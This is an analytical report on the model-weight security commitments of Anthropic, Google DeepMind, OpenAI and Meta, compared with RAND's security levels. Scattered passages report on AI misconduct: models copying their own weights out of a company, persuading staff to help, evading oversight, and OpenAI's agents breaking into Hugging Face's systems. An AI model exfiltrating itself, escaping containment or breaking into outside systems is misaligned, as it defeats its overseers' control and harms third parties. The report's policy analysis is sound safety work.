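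For automated research, the February threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
2. AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

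In Anthropic's example of the second case, computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed of progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

AI could do much of the research without crossing the threshold in the second way. Anthropic argues that other sources of improvement might slow at the same time, keeping overall progress on trend. Excluding this case makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to how well the weights need protecting, because a thief could gain a great deal from such a model even if the industry had not sped up.

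### The Roadmap's security goals

The Roadmap contains Anthropic's plans for improving security, with target dates. Anthropic calls the goals in it "not hard commitments", but it does commit to keeping a Roadmap, publishing a redacted version, and reporting whether it meets the goals. It does not have to pause training if it misses one. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot achieve it.

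Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives completed and altered goals. The following account of these changes draws on that archive and the current Roadmap.

| Security goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" projects on extreme security | 1 April 2026 | Complete, with two projects begun by 2 April |
| First phase of a mock secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Complete, according to Anthropic, but with little work on physical security |
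| Prototype for checking which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Complete and running on live traffic |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | 1 January 2027 | Still a current goal |
| "Leveling up across the board": a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still a current goal, with two areas added |

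Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would begin the moonshot projects on time. The goal was easy to meet, since Anthropic only had to choose a project, start work and set further targets. Later archived versions do not include a confidence level.

The mock environment is the project most relevant to attacks by states. Anthropic wanted to learn how its main work would run on isolated networks, with a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security, and how much productivity it would lose. On 5 May Anthropic postponed the first phase by more than four months so that staff could work on the broader list of improvements. It said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

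By October Anthropic was more optimistic. It reported that it had built prototype environments, tested their effect on productivity and listed the controls it would need. It had begun putting some of these controls into its working systems, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". This is progress, but a prototype does not protect the weights in everyday use, and Anthropic was assessing its own work.

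The second moonshot project addresses tampering more than theft. An intruder might alter a model after training or make it serve the intruder's purposes. Anthropic wants to detect this by checking that each output comes from the right set of weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began adding digital signatures to all its internal model traffic, and the signatures revealed one harmless error.

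The broader "leveling up" goal is the one most directly aimed at stopping theft. Anthropic reasons that security depends on the weakest link, so it needs to get many small things right. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to the list, because it was building more of its own data centres and running more of its own servers. The goal allows some items to remain unfinished, and any one of them could be the weak link.

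The deadline for Anthropic's "leveling up" goal, which is to strengthen its ordinary defences, is July 2027. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", which is when the second SL4 recommendation would start to apply. It expects to have met most of its goals by then and names several of them, including the moonshot projects and "eyes on everything", but not "leveling up". A model that calls for roughly SL4 security could therefore exist months before Anthropic meets the "leveling up" goal.

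### Weight security in the Risk Reports

Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must describe the security measures that protect its models and discuss how well they work. It must also assess whether its models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching industry recommendation. Any gap between its security and SL4 should therefore become public once a model crosses one of the higher thresholds.

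Risk Reports also make Anthropic's descriptions of its security somewhat binding, because Anthropic must either keep to the measures it describes or record noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. These descriptions resemble the list of implemented controls that Anthropic promised in 2023, except that Anthropic can withhold details that would help an attacker. The first report, from February 2026, covers weight security in about two pages, with an overview and a list of notable controls. Anthropic completely redacted the appendix just before those pages.

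Anthropic published its second report on 14 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and discloses a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models.

Models' improved hacking ability led to many of the changes since February. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity content, lists the appendix on weight security among the parts affected. But hacking ability is not one of the policy's four thresholds, so a model could become extremely good at breaking into computer systems without triggering either SL4 recommendation. Anyone who stole that model would gain the same ability.

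Outsiders have few ways to check what Anthropic writes about its security. Since the policy's July revision, Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction in the public version of its report and try to give a brief reason. In the same revision, it promised the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. This keeps sensitive details within a smaller group but leaves fewer people able to spot a false claim.

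Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's redactions keep readers from judging its conclusions. The Trust can request a review at other times, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so. Reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. Different reviewers can cover different parts according to their expertise, but none has to be an expert in computer security.

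## How does Google DeepMind use the RAND levels?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ties its security tiers to the RAND levels more closely than Anthropic does. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the points at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards, and recommends a security level for each. Most of these security levels use RAND's numbers and goals. Google recommends them for the whole industry, and also uses them when deciding whether to continue developing or deploying its own models.

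Google published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024, version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 still appears to be in force. Google DeepMind listed it as the newest version on its website in late July 2026, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, contains assessments against a type of threshold that version 3.1 introduced.

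### Google's own scale in version 1.0

In the first version, Google drew up its own scale and gave each level above 0 an approximate RAND equivalent, citing a RAND working paper that came before the full report.

| Google's level in 2024 | What it involves | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Normal company controls, such as multi-factor authentication and red-team tests | None given |
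| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models, locked-down storage, and development models kept apart from those in use | SL3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, except where the business needs it | SL3 to SL4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers can reach models only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | SL4 |
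| 4: Advanced protection | Weights generally out of reach of any human, on dedicated hardware that protects data even while computing with it | SL5 |

Google described specific measures, so an auditor could have checked much of this scale. But Google rated its levels too high against RAND's. It equated its Level 1 with SL3, for which RAND's benchmark includes approval by more than one person for sensitive access to weights. Google didn't restrict solo access until Level 2, and even there it exempted the core research team. It equated Level 4 with SL5, which RAND considered impossible to achieve at the time.

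Google had also left for future work the decision about which CCLs needed which security level. It had defined CCLs for biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and models that can acquire resources and run copies of themselves. It promised that no model would reach a CCL "without appropriate security mitigations", but "appropriate" had no fixed meaning without an assigned level. If the mitigations were not ready in time, Google would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

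### When each threshold received a level

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) dropped its own scale and recommended security "at a level generally aligned with" a RAND level for each misuse threshold. At that time, the misuse thresholds included AI research. From version 3.0 on, it wrote "security level 2" instead of "RAND SL 2" and explained the link in a footnote.

| Threshold, as defined in version 3.1 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
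|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons:** the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add severe expected harm | SL2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| **Cyber:** the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | SL2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| **Manipulation:** the model can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe expected harm | No threshold | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
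| **Accelerating AI research:** developers have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | SL3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| **Automating AI research:** the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | SL4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, presented the change as stronger security. The new version did strengthen security by setting a level that a model had to meet once it crossed a threshold. But it also lowered the scale. In 2024, the lowest step above normal company practice was supposed to match SL3, whereas version 2.0 assigned SL2 to the weapons and cyber thresholds and did not assign SL5 to any threshold.

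The security levels for AI research have stayed the same since 2025, but the thresholds that trigger them have changed. In version 2.0, Google included any model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. In version 3.0, Google removed the figure and the word "can", so Level 3 formally applies only after the acceleration has happened. However, a thief could gain as much from a model that its developer had not yet used in this way. Google reduces this problem by setting earlier alert thresholds to warn it that a CCL is near.

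Version 3.0 also dropped a second cyber threshold, for models that drastically cut the cost of attacking poorly protected organisations. Google had recommended SL2 for that one as well.

Google's commitment to stop also became weaker. In 2024, Google listed a hold on development or deployment as one of the responses it would make if its mitigations were late. In version 2.0, it wrote that its plan in that case "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 omits that statement and lists conditions under which Google will accept the risk of further development or deployment. One is that security has reached the recommended level, or that Google otherwise judges it adequate.

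In version 3.1, Google added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds meant to identify significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons, and another covers models that might evade human oversight. Google recommends no particular security level for either.

### The reasons for each level

In its explanations, Google weighs the harm from a stolen model against the "costs to innovation" of protecting it. Google does not define these costs, but they presumably include slower work for researchers who need access to the weights.

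For weapons, Google accepts that defences against some of these threats are hard to build and that a leak could be highly damaging, but it relies on the argument that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be skilled at stealing it. Google made this argument only about attackers with few resources in version 2.0 and extended it to those with medium resources in version 3.0.

Google's argument about cyber capability is different because it says models with this capability "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It still recommends no higher level, because defenders could respond to a theft with automated cyber-defence and society could adapt in other ways. It concludes that stronger security and its costs are "likely not warranted". In version 2.0, Google had reasoned that better defence made the net harm of a theft ambiguous, even though the stolen model might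 help attack national governments and critical infrastructure.

This depends on defenders adapting faster than the thief can attack. They might, if the developer's own model finds and fixes flaws at scale before anyone exploits them. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and if a state steals a model without being noticed, nobody has a reason to hurry. Google doesn't estimate how fast defenders would adapt or how fast a thief could attack. Google's level also doesn't depend simply on who would want the model, since Google expects interest from states but recommends a tier that is not designed to stop them.

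Google expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly and thinks social defences could limit large-scale misuse, so it rules out security measures with substantial costs. This is the least settled of its recommendations, because Google calls the threshold exploratory and says research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

Google is much more concerned about models that speed up AI research. Its argument for Level 3 is that a thief could use one to build more powerful models and gain other dangerous capabilities, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. Google goes no higher because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a larger system of tools and working methods, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. That is plausible, but the weights would be more useful to a thief who also copied the tools or could rebuild them.

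Google recommends Level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, accepting the drawbacks of "exceptional security". Anyone with such a model and enough computing power could soon have capabilities far beyond those covered by the other thresholds, and there might be no effective defence. Google does not explain why it chose Level 4 over Level 5, although its 2024 scale included a rough equivalent of SL5.

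Google describes the controls for these two higher levels only briefly. Level 3 may add measures that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, harden the infrastructure and stop data from leaving. Level 4 may add measures that isolate the weights, strengthen data centre security and reduce the number of points where an attacker could get in.

Google also wants security to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company. It acknowledges that RAND did not design its levels for this case, but says it uses them because they are the most useful reference available. The mismatch matters most for automated research, where a model may already have access to internal systems that an outside attacker would first have to break into.

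### What Level 2+ adds

Level 2+ is the tier most relevant to Google's current models. Google wrote in its October 2026 safety report that it could not rule out that, before mitigations, the model was approaching the weapons and cyber thresholds (quoted in Zvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

Google supplements the SL2 baseline, which leaves out insiders, with measures "designed to address risks from insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". It does not define either group or say whether an employee working for a foreign government counts as an insider. Anthropic explicitly excluded that case from ASL-3.

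Google gives six examples of what the additional measures "may include":

- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes, or isolated environments, for processing any input that Google does not trust
- red-team exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers, including "advanced persistent threat" groups, a term for skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for long periods
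- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

The review of training data addresses tampering more than theft. In version 3.1, Google widened the purpose of its security measures to include preventing unauthorised changes to the weights, which could remove a model's safeguards without anyone taking a copy. RAND built its levels around theft, so the SL2 baseline offers less guidance on tampering.

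None of the six is mandatory, and the list does not show how much new work the tier requires. Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google counts background checks among the baseline controls that already protect it against staff who misuse a model. Level 2+ may therefore partly describe what Google already does, so the change from 2 to 2+ does not prove that Google's security improved in April 2026. The written tier is still useful because it gives other developers something to match.

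Google's examples for Level 2+ don't include approval by a second person. Google mentions preventing unilateral access only at Level 3, so a trusted employee might still be able to copy the weights alone under Level 2+. Background checks and monitoring make that less likely, but they depend on identifying an untrustworthy employee in time. The omission is harder to explain because Level 2+ is aimed partly at insiders, and Google made this control central to its second level in 2024.

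Google also barely changed its stated reasons for the levels when it raised the tier. For weapons, it still treats theft by OC3-level attackers as unlikely, although that class consists of cybercrime syndicates and insiders, who closely resemble the attackers Google had just added. This old argument explains why Google once thought Level 2 was enough, but not why it added the "+". Google also gives no reason for the "+" for cyber and manipulation, where it argues only against doing more. It may have been thinking of capable thieves who sell or publish the weights, but it did not say so.

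Google did little to publicise the change. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, points out that version 3.1 was the only version without a press release. Google added a note to its announcement of version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The note mentions the tracked capability levels and a fuller account of risk management, but not Level 2+. The framework's changelog lists Level 2+ and gives its purpose as protection against "non-state actors and insider threats".

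### What footnote 6 leaves open

In footnote 6 of version 3.1, repeated from version 3.0, Google says that "Security level N" refers to controls and detection "generally aligned with RAND SL N". Google adds that this means aligned with RAND's goals and principles, not its benchmarks. It made the same distinction in the main text of version 2.0.

For example, RAND's goal for Level 3 is security that can probably stop crime syndicates or insiders. Google aims for security broadly in line with that goal, but it does not have to adopt benchmark measures such as two independent layers of security.

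To support this, Google quotes RAND's caution about treating the benchmarks as a standard. The quotation is fair, and a company that designs many of its own chips and systems may have sound reasons to protect them in its own way. But RAND also regarded the benchmarks as minimums. It cautioned against letting them replace a security team's judgement, which is a weaker claim than saying a developer can meet the goal without most of the list.

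Because of footnote 6, outsiders cannot tell which measures Google has in place. Version 3.0 listed measures that Level 2 "may include", such as physical security, secure storage of models and protection for staff devices, but version 3.1 omits that list. Readers now have only RAND's SL2, without RAND's own measures, to tell them what the baseline of Level 2+ is.

Google also does not explain how it decides that it has reached a goal. It says that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and other assessments, but it does not say what result would count as failure. When a model reaches a CCL, Google prepares a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, as part of its process for releasing and using models. It describes no equivalent document for the security of the weights. Anthropic's version 2.0 was loosely worded, but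 it did require a report on whether security met the standard.

The problem is greatest for Level 2+. RAND has no SL2+, so the formula in footnote 6 gives a goal for the baseline but not for the added protection. RAND defines its levels by results, whereas Google says only that its extra measures are "designed to address" certain risks. Measures can fail to do what they were designed to do, so an insider's theft of the weights would not by itself show that Google had fallen short of Level 2+.

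Google could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing which benchmark measures it uses at each level and describing, in general terms, what it uses in place of the others. It could do this without treating RAND's lists as binding.

### Who is supposed to meet the levels

Google presents its levels as "the minimum appropriate level of security the field of frontier AI should apply" and adds that its own security may commonly exceed them. It says the recommendations will be effective only if all leading developers adopt them, and would otherwise be "of limited social utility".

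Google DeepMind called this a collective action problem in its announcement of version 2.0. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief will go to the one with the weakest protection, and strong security at the others achieves little. Google makes this point most forcefully about the automation of AI research, where it recommends Level 4 but emphasises that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

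The sentence can be read as an appeal to other developers or as a condition on what Google will do. Google's rules for accepting risk support the first reading, because they refer to the recommended level for every CCL and do not mention waiting for competitors. But Google never promises to apply Level 4 if other developers do not, and the same rules let it accept less security.

Google has also made it easier to lower its recommended levels. In version 2.0, it said it might adjust a level if a model was no more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, the comparison is with publicly available models "that have weaker security applied". A competitor's poor security can now justify a lower level, whether or not the competitor's model has proved harmless. This follows from the collective action argument, but it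 also allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for everyone.

The argument is weakest for the first company to automate AI research. No other developer would have an equivalent model to steal, so that company's security alone would determine whether a thief could get one. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to delay in some circumstances if it has a significant lead. Google has no comparable rule for Level 4.

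Google acknowledged in 2025 that the security it may need "will take time" to build, and it urged developers to work faster towards common standards. No version of the framework gives a date by which Google expects to be ready for Level 3 or Level 4.

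## What security does OpenAI require at High and Critical capability?

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, but has published a list of security controls only for High. The list is in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, which was apparently still the latest in mid-November 2026. OpenAI commits to a set of practices but, unlike Google, does not cite RAND or say how strong an attack its security should withstand.

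### The 2023 beta

In the first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 18 December 2023, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

OpenAI gave each model two scores per area, measuring what it could do without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and with them (post-mitigation). For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI tested versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. OpenAI used the post-mitigation score to decide whether it could release a model or develop it further, and the pre-mitigation score to decide how well to protect it. As in Anthropic's 2023 policy, safeguards did not reduce the security a model needed, because a thief can remove them.

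OpenAI promised to tailor its security to prevent exfiltration of any model that scored high or critical in any area before mitigation. The stronger security had to be ready by the time a model reached high, so OpenAI planned to forecast its models' scores. It also planned to repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

The beta left the substance of this security open. OpenAI defined it as network and computing controls "as assessed and implemented by the Security team", so the people who built the controls also judged them. It gave three examples of what the controls might involve:

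- limiting access to a short list of named people, with a strict approval process
- running the model only in restricted environments
- giving information security a higher priority

OpenAI came closest to defining which attackers were in scope in two worked examples. In one, a new model scores high in persuasion, and OpenAI has to prevent theft by "relevant actors", probably including foreign disinformation groups. In the other, OpenAI forecasts a critical score in cybersecurity within six months and has to deal with "all newly relevant actors". The attackers in scope therefore depended on who would want the model, and could grow in number as it became more capable. OpenAI never listed them for each area, and version 2 leaves the question to OpenAI's internal threat models.

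The beta also considered theft by the model itself, counting a model as critical in autonomy if it could copy its own weights out of the company "under current prevailing security". The threshold depended on OpenAI's defences, so better security could keep the same model below critical. OpenAI's sample tests included checking whether a model could break through any important layer of defence around its weights and whether it could persuade an employee to copy them.

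### Which models need the High controls

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI applies these levels in three areas.

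| Area | High threshold | Required at High | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | High security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human help |
| **Cybersecurity** | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | High security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release, and against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Builds working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
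| **AI self-improvement** | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High security controls | Automates AI research fully |

OpenAI considers AI research fully automated if a research agent outperforms human scientists, or if a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

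OpenAI requires the same security controls whenever a model reaches the High threshold in any of the three areas. Google, by contrast, recommends stronger security for models that accelerate AI research than for models that help with weapons.

High capability in self-improvement triggers only the security controls. In the other two areas, a customer could use the model directly to attack a network or make a weapon, so OpenAI also has to prevent misuse. A research assistant gives customers no such direct route to severe harm, which is probably why OpenAI requires no safeguards on its use. OpenAI says it requires the security controls to prepare for later models. It expects to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, and wants to have made significant progress on them by High. But it sets no intermediate steps between the two thresholds,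 so outsiders cannot measure that progress.

Version 2 also removed some of the abilities that used to trigger stronger security. OpenAI now handles persuasion outside the framework, and it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. The ability to survive and replicate without human help is on the same list. A model that might escape with its own weights therefore needs the High controls only if it reaches High in one of the three tracked areas. However, a model able to break out of OpenAI's systems might well reach the cybersecurity threshold.

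The timing of OpenAI's tests is a further weakness. OpenAI wrote that High models need "appropriate security controls as they are developed", whereas safeguards against misuse can wait until release. However, it requires its standard tests only before deployment. It will test a model partway through training if it forecasts a severe risk at that stage, and will begin work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross a threshold. If the forecast is wrong, a High model could exist for some time before OpenAI recognises it as High. Version 2 does not repeat the beta's promise to test again whenever effective compute more than doubles.

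### The practices in Appendix C.3

OpenAI sets out its High security standard in Appendix C.3, under six headings.

| Heading | Examples of what OpenAI requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling and risk management | Systematic models of internal and external threats; regular reviews | Which attackers to include, and how often to review |
| Layered defence | Physical security, divided networks, isolated workloads and encryption; "zero trust", which means checking every request even from inside the network | How many layers, and how strong each must be |
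| Access management | Access according to job and need; multi-factor authentication on company-managed devices; access logs | Whether a second person must approve access to a model |
| Secure development and supply chain | Automated code analysis; approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure; vetting of suppliers | Which infrastructure is critical |
| Operations | On-call staff at all hours; prompt response to incidents; red-team exercises | How quickly to fix known flaws, and what the red team must fail to do |
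| Audit and transparency | Regular outside audits; public summaries of findings and key figures | How often, and what result is good enough |

OpenAI is not entirely clear about how binding the list is. It introduces all of Appendix C as illustrative and says readers should not treat the examples as definitive. But in C.3 it writes that it "will require the following practices for High capability models", and in its table of thresholds it refers to this part of the appendix as the High standard. The sensible reading is that the practices are mandatory and OpenAI can decide the details.

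An auditor could easily check some of these requirements, such as whether staff use multi-factor authentication and whether someone is on call overnight. OpenAI's promise to publish summaries of security audits is also useful, as long as the summaries include failures.

OpenAI is much less specific about the controls that would matter most in a theft. It says access to models "may require additional approvals", so its standard, unlike RAND's SL3 benchmark, does not rule out one authorised employee acting alone to copy the weights. OpenAI does require several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, but an employee could copy the weights without making such a change.

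Appendix C.3 does not mention weights or exfiltration. OpenAI sets no limit on the number of copies of the weights, where staff may store them, or how much data can leave the network. Most of the practices in the appendix would suit any large software company, and several resemble the controls in Anthropic's ASL-2 standard. OpenAI applies some of them to all its models and does not explain which are new at High, so crossing that threshold might change little.

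OpenAI designed its security to protect against "external and internal adversaries". Read literally, this phrase covers all outsiders, from hobbyists to intelligence agencies, and all insiders, from angry employees to trained spies. On that reading, it includes more kinds of attackers than Anthropic's ASL-3 does, but OpenAI doesn't promise a particular degree of protection against any of them.

OpenAI commits to security practices but sets no goal for them, which is the opposite of Google's gap. A theft would not by itself show that OpenAI had broken its standard, since OpenAI might have followed every listed practice.

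OpenAI has a general method that could fill this gap. For each safeguard against misuse, it chooses a measure of effectiveness and a result that the safeguard must achieve, and it wrote that its method for security controls is similar. In the appendix, OpenAI suggests measures for misuse safeguards, such as how many resources a tester needs to get past them and how long OpenAI takes to fix a newly found jailbreak, but it suggests none for security. A comparable security measure might be how close a hired team of attackers gets to the weights within a month.

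The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews a report on the safeguards and advises whether they are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards.

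### What version 2 leaves unsaid about Critical

For Critical models, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but it had not yet written that standard. It said only that its approach would have to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, as well as misaligned models. It named no specific controls and did not say whether they should stop attacks by states.

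The conditions for resuming work are also loose. OpenAI does not have to publish the Critical standard or have anyone outside the company approve it. Besides a written standard, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but the same people who approve the High safeguards would decide whether these are sufficient.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra. The next day, it announced stricter controls in a post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, rather than in an updated framework. The controls include isolated test environments, restrictions on network and tool access, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI paused only the work on Astra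 that did not yet meet the new requirements.

These measures are the closest thing to a published Critical tier, but OpenAI did not explain what it had enhanced. The High standard already included encryption, so the change could be anything from better key management to special hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs, and these would stop very different attackers.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

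On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new rules on advanced AI in California and the European Union. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

The new document has three risk tiers, and its definitions of Tiers 2 and 3 for weapons and cyberattacks are almost identical to those of High and Critical. But these tiers grade only what a model can do. OpenAI describes a single set of security measures for its frontier models, with nothing extra at Tier 3:

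- **Model weights:** encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as approval by several people and detailed logs, along with physical protection of the sites that host the weights
- **Access through internal interfaces:** authorised staff only, with monitoring and limits on the rate of use
- **Insiders:** screening and training for employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and isolated environments for running models, with outgoing connections restricted by default
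- **Checks:** red-team exercises, penetration tests, outside audits and certification to general security standards

This short list has more detail on weight protection than Appendix C.3. OpenAI names the weights, gives approval by several people as an example of how it controls access to them, and restricts outgoing connections. It also describes these as measures it uses now, which would make it easier to hold OpenAI accountable for a false description than for a vague plan. OpenAI probably uses "unreleased" weights to mean those it has not made public, including the weights of models it already sells access to.

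The list still lacks detail as a security standard. OpenAI calls it non-exhaustive and does not say whether approval by several people applies to every copy of the weights. OpenAI promises to protect the weights from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise" but does not specify which attackers it has in mind, and again does not mention RAND. The two documents describe the kinds of controls OpenAI has, but not how well those controls should work or how they change between High and Critical.

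The newer document has a better revision schedule. OpenAI must assess it at least once a year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. OpenAI also promises a yearly review of the Preparedness Framework, but sets no deadline for publishing changes to it.

### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the rewrite was already under way.

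OpenAI does not appear to have published the result by mid-November. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that on 29 September the company was still "working on a framework to codify" its newer safety practices. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical. OpenAI was therefore using the Critical threshold while the only published framework defining it still had no security standard for it.

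The August announcement does show what OpenAI had been working on. It required "the strictest level of security safeguards" for work on Astra and for other cyber-related work, which implies that it has an internal scale with at least one lower level. OpenAI has not published that scale. It did describe several of the controls it was introducing:

- stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model
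- network barriers designed so that one compromised service cannot open a path to the internet or other internal networks
- fewer standing privileges, meaning access rights that stay switched on when nobody needs them
- simulated attacks, increasingly carried out by OpenAI's own models

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then introduced these controls, mainly to keep models from getting out. Some would also make the weights harder to steal, because an intruder who takes over one service would have more difficulty reaching them, and fewer employees would have permanent access. But the controls offer little protection against someone whose job requires access to the weights.

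*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's 18 November post on handling risk from training to release, has the same emphasis. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes on virtual machines, inside a network perimeter that cuts off the whole computing cluster. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before outside release.

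Cutting the training cluster off from the internet should make weight theft harder too, because a remote thief has to get terabytes of data out. The benefit is smaller once a model is in use, because copies of the weights must then run on systems that answer requests from employees or customers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, lists data leaks and sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations among the risks OpenAI monitors during internal use. Weights could count as sensitive information, but the risk listed is a model sending data out. The summary doesn't mention a security tier for weights or a class of human attacker that OpenAI expects to stop.

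## What do Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and other developers promise?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write about weight security at some length, while most other developers give it a few paragraphs. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI each had a safety framework by the end of 2025. Meta, Microsoft and xAI revised theirs in 2026, but Amazon appears to have kept its first version. Of the four, only Microsoft says which attackers a particular security tier should stop. Amazon and xAI do not grade their security.

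### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the company's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025. Meta announced the new version a day later in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), along with a safety report on its model Muse Spark.

Meta says in its framework that it protects weights from "internal and external threat actors" but does not specify which ones. It distinguishes states from other groups, and skilled people from unskilled ones, only when it considers who might misuse a model. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Meta expects its security to stop a criminal group, let alone an intelligence service.

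Meta gives each model one of three risk levels, based on what the model could do before Meta adds safeguards. The levels refer to "threat scenarios", ways a model could help cause a catastrophe.

| Risk level | When it applies | Security for the weights | What Meta may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate or lower** | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model | Deploy it |
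| **High** | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Heightened access controls, and protections against tampering and exfiltration | Deploy it once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower |
| **Critical** | Developing the model further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deploying it could make one possible and Meta cannot reduce that risk | Heightened access controls under senior oversight, to prevent tampering and exfiltration as far as is feasible and practicable | Develop it further only if catastrophic risks are acceptable, and deploy it only once they are moderate or lower |

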